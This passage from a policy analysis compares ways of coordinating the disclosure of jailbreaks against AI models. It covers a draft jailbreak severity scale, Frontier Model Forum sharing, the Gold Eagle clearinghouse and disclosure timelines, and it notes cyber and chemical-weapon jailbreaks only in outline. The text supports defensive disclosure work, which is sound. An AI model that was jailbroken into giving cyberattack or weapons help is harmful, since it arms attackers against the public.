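Both designs need an agreed way to grade jailbreaks. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed what can happen without one. According to CNAS, researchers at Amazon and other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model. Anthropic called the problem a potential narrow jailbreak and said it had received only verbal evidence, while the US government said the evidence came from a highly credible partner. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all public access.

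Anthropic later restored access and published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Quartz (2026) reported. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. Anthropic bases the grade on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
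- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work for?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, the grade is 0 regardless of the other answers. Otherwise, the four scores together set a minimum grade, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

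Under the last question, a technique scores 0 for discoverability if a trusted finder keeps it confidential and gets the full score if it is already public. A finder whose report the developer ignores therefore keeps its grade low by waiting, and can raise it by publishing. A coordinator could avoid rewarding publication by giving each jailbreak two grades, one that reflects its current secrecy and one that assumes it has leaked.

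Reviewers may also raise the grade if a fix is not likely soon. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that exploits something fundamental to the model and would take a long time to fix. It is less clear that reviewers could raise a grade because a developer had not responded to a report, although the effect on the public would be the same.

Grades can also become outdated. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find the 2021 Log4j flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious when no other tool could find the flaw, but it adds nothing now that every scanner detects it. A coordinator with a long embargo would have to grade a jailbreak again before publishing it.

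The draft covers only cyberattacks, so it could not have graded the chemical weapons jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has continued work on a common scale. In November it proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the usual severity scale for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The system covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

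A common severity scale would help most when developers reply but dispute how serious a report is, which Gleave says happens even to his organisation. The scale can't make a silent developer answer, but a coordinator could use a report's grade to decide how urgently to warn others.

### What the large companies share

Members of the Frontier Model Forum can also exchange jailbreaks under a voluntary agreement that all of them signed in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks and poisoned data, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and dangerous new capabilities.

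The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have used their agreement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures. The exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often a warning from one company led another to repair its model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

The Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee that its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole 2026). In 2025, CERT/CC wrote to seven companies about two jailbreaks, and three of those companies (DeepSeek, Mistral AI and X) are not among the Forum's members. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies, which could reach some of those outside it.

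An independent finder can't count on the agreement either. If they report a jailbreak to Anthropic, Anthropic may pass it to the other members but doesn't have to. The public finds out only if a company decides to publish it.

### Gold Eagle

The US government's new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, mainly handles flaws in ordinary software rather than in AI products. AI has made flaws in ordinary software much easier to find, and the government wants the important ones fixed sooner. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury to form the clearinghouse "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. Another law firm, Steptoe, lists the clearinghouse's tasks as coordinating searches for flaws, confirming the findings and deciding which repairs come first.

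Gold Eagle was already accepting vulnerabilities when it launched in July, according to the White House (2026). The launch statement covers flaws in software and networks but doesn't mention jailbreaks or set a date for making flaws public. A flaw in software such as SGLang might qualify, especially if a bank or power company runs it, but a prompt that gets a chatbot to describe a chemical weapon seems to fall outside Gold Eagle's purpose.

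Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that the government had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse* that analysts immediately asked whether Gold Eagle could get flaws repaired as well as found. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts interviewed a month later thought the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

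### If the developer never joins or answers

Suppose a finder discovers a jailbreak that works on two American chatbots and on an open model from a company in China. Only the American companies ever respond, and thousands of people have already downloaded the Chinese company's model.

| Arrangement | Default publication date | Who controls the details of the attack | Reach abroad | Route to deployers of the open model |
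|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | The finder, except in CERT/CC's own note | Can write to any developer | Public note and private warnings |
| Disclosure Coordination Center | Set by the Center for sensitive flaws | Not settled | Could write to any developer | Hosting sites and app developers |
| FLARE-AI | None | The finder | Any recipient that accepts reports | Hosting sites, if the finder selects them |
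| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | After a limited embargo of unstated length | The clearinghouse, through its agreement with the finder | All affected developers | None named |
| CNAS's government process | None | The US government | Strongest over American companies | None named |
| Frontier Model Forum | None | The companies | Six American members | None |
| Gold Eagle | None announced | Not settled at launch | Voluntary, with a focus on American infrastructure | Infrastructure operators, for software flaws |

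None of these arrangements can make the Chinese company repair its model. The CNAS process comes closest to forcing developers to act because the US government can restrict American companies, as it did with Fable 5. But cutting off public access, one of the strongest responses CNAS lists, can't remove a model from the computers of people who have downloaded it.

The Disclosure Coordination Center has the best plan for reaching deployers, because it would notify hosting sites and companies that build on the affected model, but it would need to know who those companies were. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuned models, so FLARE-AI can't yet trace every altered version. A public warning would still be the only way to reach many deployers.

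A warning also needs a date that doesn't depend on the developer. The limited embargo in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan could provide one, but only if the clearinghouse announces the embargo's length in advance and counts from the finder's first report of the flaw. Otherwise, participating companies could keep asking for more time while users of the unresponsive developer's model received no warning.

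The coordinator could release information in stages, as a finder can. After 45 days, for example, it could name the affected models, publish their severity grades and tell deployers what to restrict, while keeping the prompt private.

An outside coordinator could also do some of what a silent developer fails to do, especially confirm that the attack works. This is easier for the open model because the coordinator can run its own copy, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. To test a closed chatbot, the coordinator would need an account, and a company that had never agreed to take part might suspend the account or object that the tests broke its terms.

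The statistics that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would put some pressure on companies that don't take part, but the clearinghouse would have to choose them carefully. Suppose one company fixes nine out of ten jailbreaks in an average of 20 days, while another fixes one out of ten in five days and ignores the rest. If the clearinghouse publishes only the average time for completed fixes, the second company looks four times faster. The clearinghouse should also publish how many reports remain open and for how long.

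### Objections

A thief who broke into a clearinghouse might get unrepaired jailbreaks for every developer's models instead of just one developer's. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that centralising reports could attract attackers, but reply that FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally and that finders control where they go. This protects FLARE-AI's server, but the recipients still have to store the reports.

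Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearinghouse would store jailbreaks for training filters. In response to the risk this creates, they say the clearinghouse would store them securely and vet submitters. They also point out that the present system has its own dangers, because someone who finds a jailbreak but has no good way to report it may publish it or sell it on the black market.

Another reply, not made by the proposers, is that the clearinghouse could delete a model's harmful answers once specialists had checked them, and keep only the prompt and the grade. Telling many organisations at once also raises the chance of a leak. The clearinghouse could reduce that risk by first sending most of them only a summary and a test result.

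**Capture by the funders.** The companies that paid for the rewards would also help write the grading scale, and they might resist a body that kept embarrassing them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that no single company should control the standard, that outside specialists would check the dangerous answers, and that published statistics would reveal problems. These protections are useful against one company lowering its own grades, but weaker if all the companies prefer lower grades or threaten to leave together.

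The companies could instead pay a fixed sum several years in advance, so that an unwelcome grade wouldn't immediately affect the budget, though the proposal doesn't include this. Public funding would replace the companies' influence with the government's. Under the CNAS plan, the NSA would receive unrepaired jailbreaks that might be useful for its own spying, which raises a worry similar to the one about China's ministries. CNAS doesn't address this conflict of interest.

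A coordinator would add delay, because every report would have to wait for somebody to check it. According to *Policy Pulse*, Anthropic has said that human review limits how many of the software flaws found by its models it can disclose. By late August 2026, at most one in five of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed had a public identifier. Jailbreaks could create a similar queue. In research that Gleave took part in, simple combinations of public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested.

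The proposers reply that a standard report is quicker to process and that one submission can reach everybody. This is plausible, but FLARE-AI has not yet shown it in practice. A finder can also avoid most of the delay by writing to the developer and the coordinator on the same day. The coordinator could grade one example from each family of jailbreaks instead of every variation.

One objection to a new coordinator is that it would duplicate CERT/CC by sending the same email to developers who have already ignored CERT/CC. FLARE-AI's designers reply that they want to connect existing channels rather than compete with them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also treat FLARE-AI's link to CERT/CC as a first step towards the clearinghouse they propose.

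A specialist body could still handle jailbreaks that CERT/CC might decline as minor. It could also pay finders and have biologists and chemists ready to check whether an answer was dangerous. But it could do this as a unit inside CERT/CC, which already has a disclosure deadline, a case platform and contacts at many companies.

Meanwhile, the government's systems are becoming more complicated. Gold Eagle was set to work within VINCE and supplement existing efforts, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Poireault (2026) reported in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* that CISA began moving its own cases in September to VINCE-NT, a new platform with more automation. CERT/CC kept using the old platform.

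Since 17 November 2026, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. A finder who sends a report to CERT/CC through FLARE-AI may therefore need to send CISA a separate copy.
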